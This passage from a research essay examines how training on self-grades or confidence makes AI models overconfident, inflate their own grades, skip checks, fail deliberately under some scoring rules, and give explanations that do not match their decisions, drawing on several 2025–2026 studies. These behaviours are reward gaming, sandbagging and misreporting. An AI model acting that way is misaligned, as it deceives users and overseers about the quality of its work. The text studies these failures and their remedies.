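If the developer doubles the weight on the quadratic score, an honest model's expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. The model would then do better to fail hard questions on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward avoids this problem if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the model reports almost no confidence.

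They also show how to build such rewards from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is above t. With t at two thirds, a wrong answer scores −2, which matches the developer's payoff from shipping. Combining quizzes with many different thresholds gives a reward that favours both correct answers and honest reports of confidence.

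The main practical limitation of a proper score is that someone has to find out what happened, which may be expensive. Developers could score a random tenth of the system's work and multiply those scores by ten, which would make the reward noisier without changing its expected value. This would work only if the system couldn't predict which work they would score.

### How overconfidence teaches a system not to check

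So far, the system has known the true probability. Now suppose it believes the program is correct with probability 0.95, when the true probability is still 0.7, and its reward equals its confidence. It expects to earn 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 if it tests the program, the same as if it doesn't. But over many programs, it earns an average of only 0.7 when it tests, compared with 0.95 when it doesn't.

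Training responds to the rewards the system receives. If the system tests half of its programs, its average reward is 0.825. On average, runs without a test earn 0.125 more than this and runs with a test earn 0.125 less, so training makes testing less common. The system learns to skip the test by trial and error, without needing to fear the truth or even expect bad news.

Like Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists, the system has no reason of its own to avoid the test, but training can still teach it to. The next table shows how testing changes each reward when the system believes the probability is 0.95 but it is actually 0.7.

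| Reward | Gain the system expects | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the program is correct | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 if that confidence is at least 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 1 if that confidence is at least 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Confidence in the likelier verdict | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic proper score | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Overconfidence reverses the effect of the bar at 0.9, because the system now clears it without testing. Under the quadratic score, overconfidence makes testing more valuable, because the test also prevents confident mistakes. That score also rewards the system for becoming less overconfident. An underconfident system, with a belief of 0.5, would learn to test even if its reward equalled its confidence, because testing would raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.7.

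There is good evidence that AI systems are often overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 software tasks to three leading models of the time. They then showed each finished piece of code to another copy of the model that wrote it, which could read the files but not run tests, and asked for the probability that the code was correct.

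| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models predicted their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. All the models overestimated their success rates, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

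Models can also underestimate their success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude for estimates three quarters of the way through a task, they averaged 17 percent, below its success rate. The estimates also depended on how the researchers asked. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered Claude's estimates by 16 percentage points for faulty code and 8 for correct code. This may have helped it distinguish faulty code from correct code, although the difference could be due to chance. If the reward equalled the estimate, training would discourage this more critical review.

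Test results could also correct the system's confidence in later programs. If its belief fell to 0.7, testing would no longer lower its average reward. So the outcome of training depends on whether the system becomes better calibrated before it stops testing. Each skipped test is a lost chance to correct the belief, and a reward that rises with confidence pushes the belief back up.

### Motivated reasoning as misapplied reinforcement learning

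Something similar may happen in people. In his 2022 essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to explain why people believe what is comfortable. If a trip to see lions ends in a mauling, the brain should become less likely to plan such trips. But if the visual system learned the same way, the distress of seeing a lion would teach it not to recognise lions. Alexander concludes that the brain must largely protect perception from this kind of learning.

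Some actions fall between behaviour and perception, such as turning to see whether a yellowish blob is a lion. Most people would turn, but many put off opening their accounts when they suspect they owe tax. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar matters like taxes partly with circuits that respond to reward. If reward fully controlled these circuits, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done. Even a slight influence might teach people not to check.

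The overconfident system similarly learns to skip a check because checking tends to lower its reward. But Alexander's taxpayer dreads the result, while the system predicts no loss. His account also depends on a partial separation between beliefs and reward, which a language model lacks.

Alexander published several objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A reader called Fox argued that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. If a lion is present, running away is better than standing still, so noticing the lion is useful. When the situation is uncertain, the learner can rely on its beliefs, provided they follow Bayes's rule. Fox suggested that people who leave tax letters unopened may dislike the letters more than they value the information.

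The calculations above support part of Fox's argument. A system with accurate beliefs and a reward equal to its confidence loses no reward on average by checking. A system avoids checking either because its beliefs are wrong, as with overconfidence, or because the reward penalizes bad news, as with the bar at 0.6.

Other readers argued that perception needs no special protection, because failing to notice a lion would soon have much worse consequences than noticing it. Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow always feels better than a red one, and misreading the arrow has no later consequences, yet the investor doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Alexander accepted that there could be other explanations, such as that learning to misread the arrow might damage vision in general.

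Another reader suggested that evolution made a possible lion more frightening than a definite one, so that looking brings relief. The quadratic score similarly penalizes uncertainty. If an honest forecaster believes an event has probability p, their expected score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest when they are most uncertain, at p = 0.5.

### Gershman's expected prediction error

In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a different reason why overconfidence might lead to avoidance. He wants to explain how people and AI systems could choose their own goals. An agent that only maximised reward might keep returning to a goal it had already mastered. He suggests it should instead seek outcomes better than it predicted, since these disappear once it has learned what to expect.

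Let rₜ be the reward at time t, and let V̂(sₜ) be the agent's value estimate in the state sₜ. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The prediction error at each step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

A positive error means that things have turned out better than predicted. The agent maximises the expected sum of these errors:

U(s₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

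Most of the terms cancel. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), while the second, after discounting, contains −γV̂(s₁). The same happens at every later step, which leaves only the rewards and the first estimate:

U(s₀) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − V̂(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the true value of starting in s₀ and following the agent's policy. Expected prediction error is therefore true value minus estimated value. The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, and that the process continues long enough for the discounted final estimate to vanish.

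If the agent overestimates its prospects, U is negative. Gershman predicts that such an agent will avoid information that might reduce its optimism, and that an agent that underestimates its prospects will seek information. He cites the experiment by Eil and Rao and the study of Huntington's disease by Oster and colleagues as support.

The prediction doesn't follow from the equation. When an agent compares policies from a given state, V̂(s₀) is the same for all of them, so the policy with the highest true value also has the highest expected prediction error. Gershman notes that the two goals are equivalent up to a constant. In the program example, with an estimate of 0.95 and no discounting, testing first moves the estimate to 1 or 0, for an average error of 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25, and the outcome then adds no further error. If the system doesn't test, the outcome produces the same average error.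 If the system could repair half of the faults it found, testing would be better, with a total average error of 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10.

Gershman also suggests that agents should put off negative errors for as long as possible, but waiting produces errors too. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step for the outcome produces an error of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.95 = −0.095. The later disappointment adds −0.225, for a total of −0.32, which is worse than the −0.25 from getting the outcome at once.

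Overestimation can affect which goal an agent chooses when each goal has its own estimate. Suppose one program has a true chance of success of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.95, while another has a true chance of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.3. The agent prefers the second program because its expected prediction error is 0.1, compared with −0.25 for the first. However, the agent is avoiding a disappointing task rather than evidence about that task.

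The same distinction applies to a 1974 experiment with pigeons that Gershman discusses. The birds could choose between an option that always led to food and one that led to food half the time. They preferred the uncertain option if a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman proposes that they underestimated the uncertain option's value and so expected pleasant surprises. With a single starting estimate for both options, however, the equation favours the certain one, which provides twice as much food. His explanation works only if the birds treat the options as separate goals.

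The Huntington's data also fit less well than he suggests. People with the strongest signs of the disease underestimated their risk the most, yet they took the test more often than people without signs.

His prediction does hold if training ends before the outcome arrives. The final estimate then no longer vanishes. Without discounting, the sum of the errors is

final estimate − first estimate

An overconfident system that skips the test stays at 0.95, so its total reward is zero. If it runs the test, its estimate falls to 0.7 on average, for a total reward of −0.25. The loss is the same as when the reward equals confidence, and it can arise when developers reward each step for raising a value estimate and never add the real outcome. A system that starts at 0.5 gains 0.2 on average from testing, so it would learn to seek information, as Gershman predicts.

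Gershman argues that his measure is hard to exploit through self-deception, because an agent that expected everything to go well would never be pleasantly surprised. That protection also depends on the outcome arriving. If training stops before it does, the system can earn reward by raising a low estimate, whether or not the work has improved.

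## Experiments that train models on their own grades or confidence

In experiments with small language models, rewarding a model for the grade it gives its own work, or for its confidence, reliably raises that grade or confidence, even when the work gets worse. It is harder to tell whether the model has come to believe its work is good or has stopped looking for mistakes.

### Letting a model set its own reward

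Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the simplest case, in which a model's reward is its own written grade, between 0 and 1. They first prove that manipulating the reward is then the best policy, under three assumptions:

1. Some action always produces the maximum reward of 1.
2. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1.
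3. The manipulating action is always available.

Let γ be the discount factor. Manipulating the reward at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can earn more. A system that works honestly for one step and manipulates the reward from then on earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

which is positive for every γ. If a model's honest grades average 0.7, each honest grade costs it 0.3.

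The proof is about the best policy, which training may not find. It also gives no reason to expect the work to get worse, because a good answer with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1.

Africa and Ting then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news stories in one sentence. An automatic measure scored each summary by how much of its wording overlapped with a reference summary.

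| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama's own grade determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. Under outside reward, the outside score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, it was only about 0.20. Without the incentive, it was near zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic.

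The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 must come from the reward. The 0.55 is harder to interpret because two good summaries of one story can share few words. A summary that deserves eight out of ten may have an overlap of only 0.2, so part of the apparent overconfidence may come from comparing two different scales.

Mistral still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, which is consistent with the proof, since good work doesn't lower the reward. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, likely because the training procedure reinforced each answer together with the grade that followed it, so poor answers followed by high grades became more common. Once nearly every grade was close to 1, good and bad answers earned almost the same reward.

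### Belief or report

Africa and Ting measured what the models wrote, not the models' internal confidence. Llama may have learned only to write a high grade after any text. Letting the trained model decline tasks could test this, as the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests. If only its reports had changed, it would still tend to decline the tasks it was likely to get wrong.

The simpler explanation is that training changed what the models reported, since writing a high number is easy to learn and the reward depended on nothing else. Training lasted 500 rounds over 100 examples, so each model saw each example about five times. This showed that inflation appears quickly, but not what longer training would do to a model's confidence. Africa and Ting add that larger models might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly. Models that understood their situation might even inflate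 grades that did not affect their reward, for instance to influence whether developers deploy them.

The experiment can't show information avoidance, because the models had no test to run or refuse. It is closer to the theory of optimal expectations. No later decision depended on the grade, so inflating it did no further harm, and in the theory's simplified illustration, an agent in that position should be as optimistic as possible. But agents with optimal expectations also act on their beliefs, and these models couldn't act on their grades.

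### Rewarding confidence directly

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback skips the written grade and computes the reward from the model's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability p. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three rewards, each averaged over all the tokens in an answer:

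entropy reward = Σ p log p

self-certainty = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p)

log-probability = log p(token written)

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and the sums cover all of them. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and the entropy reward is its negative. Self-certainty is zero when every token is equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more uneven. The table shows all three for a two-token vocabulary.

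| Probabilities | Entropy reward | Self-certainty | Log-probability of the likelier token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.33 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.61 | −0.01 |

None of these rewards depends on whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues prove that maximising the entropy reward is the same as minimising entropy, and that maximising either of the other two also reduces entropy under simplifying assumptions.

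A reward for agreeing with the model's majority answer has a similar effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse it with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's current behaviour. If p is now the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for one round of training satisfies

new p/(1 − p) = e^(1/β) × old p/(1 − p)

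With β equal to 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of this distance in each round. He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1 if it keeps rising and the majority answer never changes.

Training a model on its own confidence is much closer to choosing a belief than grade inflation is. The model becomes surer without seeing any evidence, whereas a Bayesian's confidence would stay the same on average. Its probabilities also determine its answers, so it acts on the new confidence. However, the training ignores the harm a wrong answer might do. The only restraint is the penalty β, which works like the mental effort of self-deception in the economic model by Engelmann and colleagues.

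He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with the log-probability reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Why accuracy rises before it falls

Training a model to favor the answer it already prefers helps when that answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 60 percent of attempts and training makes it always give its most common answer, it will solve that problem every time. The same training makes it always fail on problems where its most common answer is wrong. Accuracy can therefore rise early in training without the model gaining any new knowledge, provided its preferred answers are right often enough.

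Some of the early gain also comes from how models present their answers. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's answers to a standard set of 500 maths problems during its training on self-certainty. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a box.

| Training steps | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
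| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Measured accuracy rose from 52.4 to 58.3 percent in the first 20 steps only because the model learned to finish and box its answers. It actually found two fewer right answers. Zhang and colleagues give the final total of right answers as 235, but that is the number of wrong answers. Their own breakdown and accuracy figures imply 261 right answers, so the total did decline, but by about half as much as they report.

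*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rewarding self-certainty first improves accuracy and then drives it towards zero. A model can begin its answer with a common mistake, a correct step or a rare mistake. Its self-certainty over the rest of the answer is lowest after the common mistake and highest after the rare one. Training multiplies the initial probabilities of these three beginnings by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ) respectively and rescales them to sum to 1, where θ grows as training continues.

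| θ | Common mistake | Correct start | Rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.2 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The correct start first replaces a less confident mistake and is then replaced by a more confident one. Real models are far more complicated, so the example shows only that one unchanging reward can produce both the rise and the fall.

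In practice, the timing varies between models. Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies on the 500 problems, in percent, for training on self-certainty:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
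| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

The last model, which its developers had already trained heavily on mathematics, was still improving at step 80. The results also depended on the choice of reward. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1 to 78.8 percent on these problems but fell from 50 to 31 percent on harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

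Experiments with longer training suggest that the fall is hard to avoid. He et al. tuned five internal rewards separately and saw a rise and then a fall with nearly all settings. Combining the most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average entropy per token led the model to pad its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict.

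*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ordinary majority-vote training with a version that leaves out every question on which the majority is wrong. Leaving those questions out kept performance stable. In ordinary training, the majority answers became less accurate before performance dropped sharply. The main cause of the drop therefore seems to be that wrong answers reinforce themselves. Leaving out these questions helps diagnose the problem, but it isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the right answers.

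### Why more questions can make it worse

A model trained with majority voting may end up giving the same answer to every question. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) tries to explain why this happened in earlier experiments with 512 or more training problems but not in those with 128 or fewer.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. Ding writes the model's leaning on question i as

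zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is a bias shared by all questions, such as a preference for one answer, and λ is the strength of the shared bias. With N questions, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives some from every question. Adding questions therefore slows the growth of each separate leaning without slowing the shared bias. If the answers are still uncertain when the shared bias becomes large, it can overturn them.

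In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when λ²NG reaches about 2.6. N is the number of questions, and G is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. If the model initially gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.62, G is about 0.51. Collapse then requires about 500 questions when λ is 0.1 and about 125 when λ is 0.2.

Ding also trained a small neural network. Removing the shared bias prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory could rank individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no forecasts were right no more often than forecasting collapse every time.

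This kind of collapse has no close parallel in the economic models. Any unanimous answer earns the full reward, so the AI model earns no extra reward by giving the same answer to different questions. It picks up its belief in that answer as a side effect of training on other questions.

### Fewer second thoughts

Zhang and colleagues' results also bear on whether internal rewards discourage checking. They counted 14 words that often mark a change of direction in a model's reasoning, including "but", "wait", "maybe" and "check". During 80 steps of training on self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 in Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.007 to 0.003 in Qwen2.5-3B.

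Training with the entropy reward could help at first. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines, 9/256, but kept trying other methods until it ran out of space. After 40 steps, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80 steps, it carelessly added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x in a different problem to get −5x instead of −13x, and it gave its answer without checking. The untrained model had checked its answer to that problem by substituting x = 1, which would have exposed the mistake.

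This is the closest these experiments come to information avoidance. But while a patient may avoid a test for fear of a bad result, the model loses reward as soon as it writes an uncertain word, even if the check would confirm its answer. Checking therefore reduces the model's reward, whereas Golman and colleagues' definition of avoidance covers only people who would refuse free information.

Counting words is also a crude way to measure checking. Lu and colleagues describe a model that, late in its training on self-certainty, repeatedly listed and verified the divisors of a number. It left out 142 each time, even though it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. The average self-certainty of its answer was 101.6, up from 93.7 at its best stage. Repeated checks are easy to predict, so they may raise the reward without catching any mistakes.

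### How far selective feedback helps

Lu and colleagues propose a stricter way to reward confidence. Their method, selective internal feedback, compares several answers to the same question as follows:

1. Sort the tokens in each answer from most to least certain.
2. Calculate the average certainty in ten groups of 100 tokens, spaced evenly along this ranking.
3. Count one answer as beating another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups.
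4. Give a reward of 1 to an answer that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.

Training ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and questions whose remaining answers all earn the same reward. A few very confident passages alone can therefore no longer raise an answer's reward.

Between steps 30 and 80 of training with the older reward, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy fell from 73.43 percent to zero. In a separate comparison, the selective method finished at 72.7 percent, 0.7 points below its peak, while the older reward finished at 62.7 percent, 7.0 points below its peak. Across 12 math and science tests, three models trained with the selective method had higher average scores at the end of training than models trained with the older reward had at their peak.

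The method greatly reduces the damage, but the evidence doesn't show that it removes the cause. The reward still depends only on confidence, so a wrong answer can still win if the model is more certain of it in most parts of the ranking. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 4.1 points between the middle and the end of training, compared with 43.9 points under the older reward. The main training run lasted only 115 steps, far short of the 1,000 at which He and colleagues saw their most stable settings fail. Lu and colleagues don't prove that the method is stable, and they tested only models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

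### When self-training sharpens confidence

A model can also become overconfident by training on text it wrote, even without any reward for confidence. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it to reproduce its answers, and repeated this for five rounds.

Accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 percent, but the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60 percent over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues rescaled the original model's confidence to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the final model was overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. On the 20 percent of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80 percent.

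Self-training doesn't have to do this. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If it learns from a large, fair sample of its own answers, 70 percent of the examples will contain the first answer, and the best fit to them is 0.7 again. Formally, if p(y) is the probability of an answer y, the average push on the model's parameters is

Σ p(y) × ∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

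where ∇ measures how a quantity changes with the parameters. The result resembles the rule that evidence leaves a Bayesian's confidence unchanged on average.

Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from this ideal. Most of it came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards one particular sample. The rest came from a common sampling method that discards the least likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.96 and the method keeps only the top 95 percent of the probability, the model always writes that token and then learns from examples in which the alternatives never appear. In a single run without either practice, entropy barely changed, from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 in the last.

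Choosing a pleasant belief can't explain the sharpening in the main experiment, because nothing in that experiment favoured confident answers. Another experiment did, by training only on the half of the answers the model was most confident in. That model ended 4.6 points overconfident, while a model trained on a random half was almost perfectly calibrated. This result fits a chosen belief better, although Sumit and colleagues ran the experiment only once and treat it as a warning.

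Most remedies fixed only part of the problem. Training on each answer once, or adding a small reward for entropy, kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy but did not clearly help it tell right answers from wrong ones. Giving less weight in training to tokens the model already predicted confidently improved this ability but left the model underconfident by 13 points. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers made it underconfident by 19 points. Rescaling the model's confidence afterwards removed most of these errors without needing the right answers.

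### Rewarding calibration instead

Rewarding only correct answers can also make models overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that this is a structural result of judging whole answers only as right or wrong, and that accuracy and calibration can conflict when one reward trains both.

The most direct remedy is to add a proper score for the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* found that adding the quadratic score to a reward for correctness substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy, on both familiar and new kinds of question. Training for correctness alone made calibration worse.

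Tan and colleagues tried a wider range of rewards. In one test, they asked questions about a set of documents after removing two at random, which made some questions much harder. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on this test after training, in percent.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Quadratic score only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
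| Correctness plus double quadratic score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

Accuracy fell to almost zero under the quadratic score alone, which rewards deliberate failure. The double quadratic score rewards deliberate failure only on hard questions, and the logarithmic score rewards it whenever the chance of success is below about 65 percent. Consistent with this, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, and some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

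The double quadratic score did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Giving the logarithmic score less than a fifth of its original weight kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training. A reward can reduce accuracy even if it gives no incentive to fail on purpose. One such reward, a hybrid of the quadratic and logarithmic scores, reduced accuracy on easy problems in the second set from 53 to 33 percent. Correctness plus the ordinary quadratic score reduced it by only about 2 points and produced a well-calibrated model on the first set.

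When a model fails deliberately, its low confidence is accurate because it has made sure that its answer is wrong. This differs from avoiding evidence or choosing a pleasant belief. The model behaves like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which uses the delusion box to produce observations that are easy to predict.

Developers can reward a model for declining when it is likely to fail, instead of rewarding stated confidence. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as "I don't know", and 0 for an error. An ideal learner would attempt a task only if its chance of success were above c. Models given standard training often failed to learn this policy. In a maze with a safe square that was easy to reach, a system trained with a fallback reward of 0.1 almost never used the square, while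 at every tested value of 0.3 or more it learned to always go there.

The difficulty is that training learns little from outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose a system falls back 99 percent of the time and succeeds 1 percent of the time, and c is 0.4. Doubling its success rate would raise its expected reward by only 0.006. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

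Doubling the success rate now adds 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, so training still strongly rewards a higher success rate.

On AIME problems, Arora and colleagues' most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, but the share of problems solved fell by 3.1 percentage points. The original model solved at most 20.9 percent, so this was a loss of at least one in seven of its correct answers. Arora and colleagues also compared their method with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, making models trained with that reward decline to answer whenever their stated confidence was below a threshold. The models trained with Arora and colleagues' method solved more problems and made fewer errors.

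## Whether AI agents decline to look at evidence

The small models in the training experiments had no clear chance to refuse a check. Other researchers have given that chance to AI agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as opening files and running commands. These researchers tested finished models, and it is not known whether the developers trained any of them on self-assessment signals. The results therefore show how agents behave, but not whether a reward for self-assessment caused the behaviour.

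### Inspecting before a launch

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models on 900 scenarios. In each one, the model plays a professional who must decide whether to launch an AI system, such as a fraud detector. It can inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch at once. If it inspects, it sees a finding and then cancels the launch, goes ahead, or goes ahead with a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns 0.

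The scenarios combine five professional fields with four features that Tafveez varied:

- The chance that an inspection reveals a problem is 10, 40 or 70 percent.
- The problem ranges from a harmless documentation error to bias against a protected group.
- Looking costs 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or triggers a review that could cancel the project.
- The evidence is a report on offer, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, or a mass of background material.

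Each model faced every scenario five times. The table shows how often it inspected when a report was on offer, in percent.

| Model | All scenarios | Negligible problems | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 85 | Nearly 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 51 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 39 | Nearly 100 |
| o3 | 48 | 15 | 89 |

Skipping is not always a mistake. Suppose that any problem would make the launch fail, and that a model that finds one halts. If q is the chance of a problem and c is the price of looking, then

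launching at once = 100(1 − q) − 150q

inspecting first = 100(1 − q) − c

The inspection is therefore worth 150q − c. At a 10 percent chance of a problem, a model should give up 10 points to look but not 30. At 70 percent, it should give up even 60. A negligible problem would not make the launch fail, so looking for one is worth nothing. By this simplified standard, o3's 15 percent is closer to the ideal than Opus 4.8's 85 percent.

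The models responded less to probability than the standard requires. Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent makes an inspection seven times as valuable, before subtracting its price, but it raised the inspection rate by only 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 4.6.

### Thrift or wilful ignorance

A model that skips an inspection may be saving points, or it may be avoiding knowledge that would oblige it to act, like people who use moral wiggle room. Tafveez separated these explanations in 50 scenarios by independently varying the points deducted for looking (0 or 60) and the duty created by finding a problem. The model had either no duty, a duty to fix the problem before launch, or a duty to fix it that might delay or cancel the project. A model that is saving points should look less often when looking deducts them, while a wilfully ignorant model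 should look less often when finding a problem creates a duty, even if no points are deducted.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty that might cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The price had the largest effect on every model. The duty reduced free inspections only for o3 and Sonnet 4.6, mostly because it put the 100 points for a launch at risk. When Tafveez kept the duty but did not mention delay or cancellation, o3 inspected in 86 percent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 96 percent.

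A duty made the other two models inspect more often when looking meant losing 60 points. With the duty that might cancel the project, GPT-5.5's rate rose from 33 to 55 percent and Opus 4.8's from 72 to 96 percent. If the models were being wilfully ignorant, the duty should have lowered these rates. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may make inspection seem like a required procedure.

o3 is a partial exception, because the duty alone lowered its rate from 100 to 86 percent. Tafveez also took 25 cases in which o3 had skipped the inspection under a duty and removed the duty. It then inspected in 64 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and none for GPT-5.5. This second result is less telling, since the change may have removed the threat of cancellation along with the duty.

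Even o3's behaviour can be explained without a preference about beliefs. An agent with a duty to fix the problems it finds can't launch with a known minor fault, so the theorem about free information doesn't apply. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of a fault too small to make the launch fail, and finding it would cancel the project. Launching at once earns 100 points, while looking first earns 60 on average, so an agent that cared only about points would refuse to look.

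Tafveez picked some of the 50 scenarios because models had often skipped the inspection in them, so the percentages don't show how common skipping is in general. The prompts told the models that evidence was available and what it would cost, while an agent at work may have to notice for itself that something is missing.

### What the stated reasons can show

Tafveez asked the models to explain each decision in a few sentences and had another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, classify the explanations. It labelled at least 99 percent of the reasons for skipping as weighing costs and benefits, and none as wilful ignorance.

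This is weak evidence that wilful ignorance was absent. The prompts supplied points and probabilities, which encouraged models to answer in those terms. The classifier also counted an explanation as wilful ignorance only if the model wrote that not knowing was useful in itself, and a model could avoid evidence without writing that.

The explanations were also unreliable where Tafveez could check them. He changed one feature of a scenario at a time and recorded whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the feature. When he raised the chance of a problem to 70 percent, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in more than 90 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. Presenting scattered background material as a report reversed 48 to 80 percent of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but only 20 to 68 percent of the explanations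 mentioned it.

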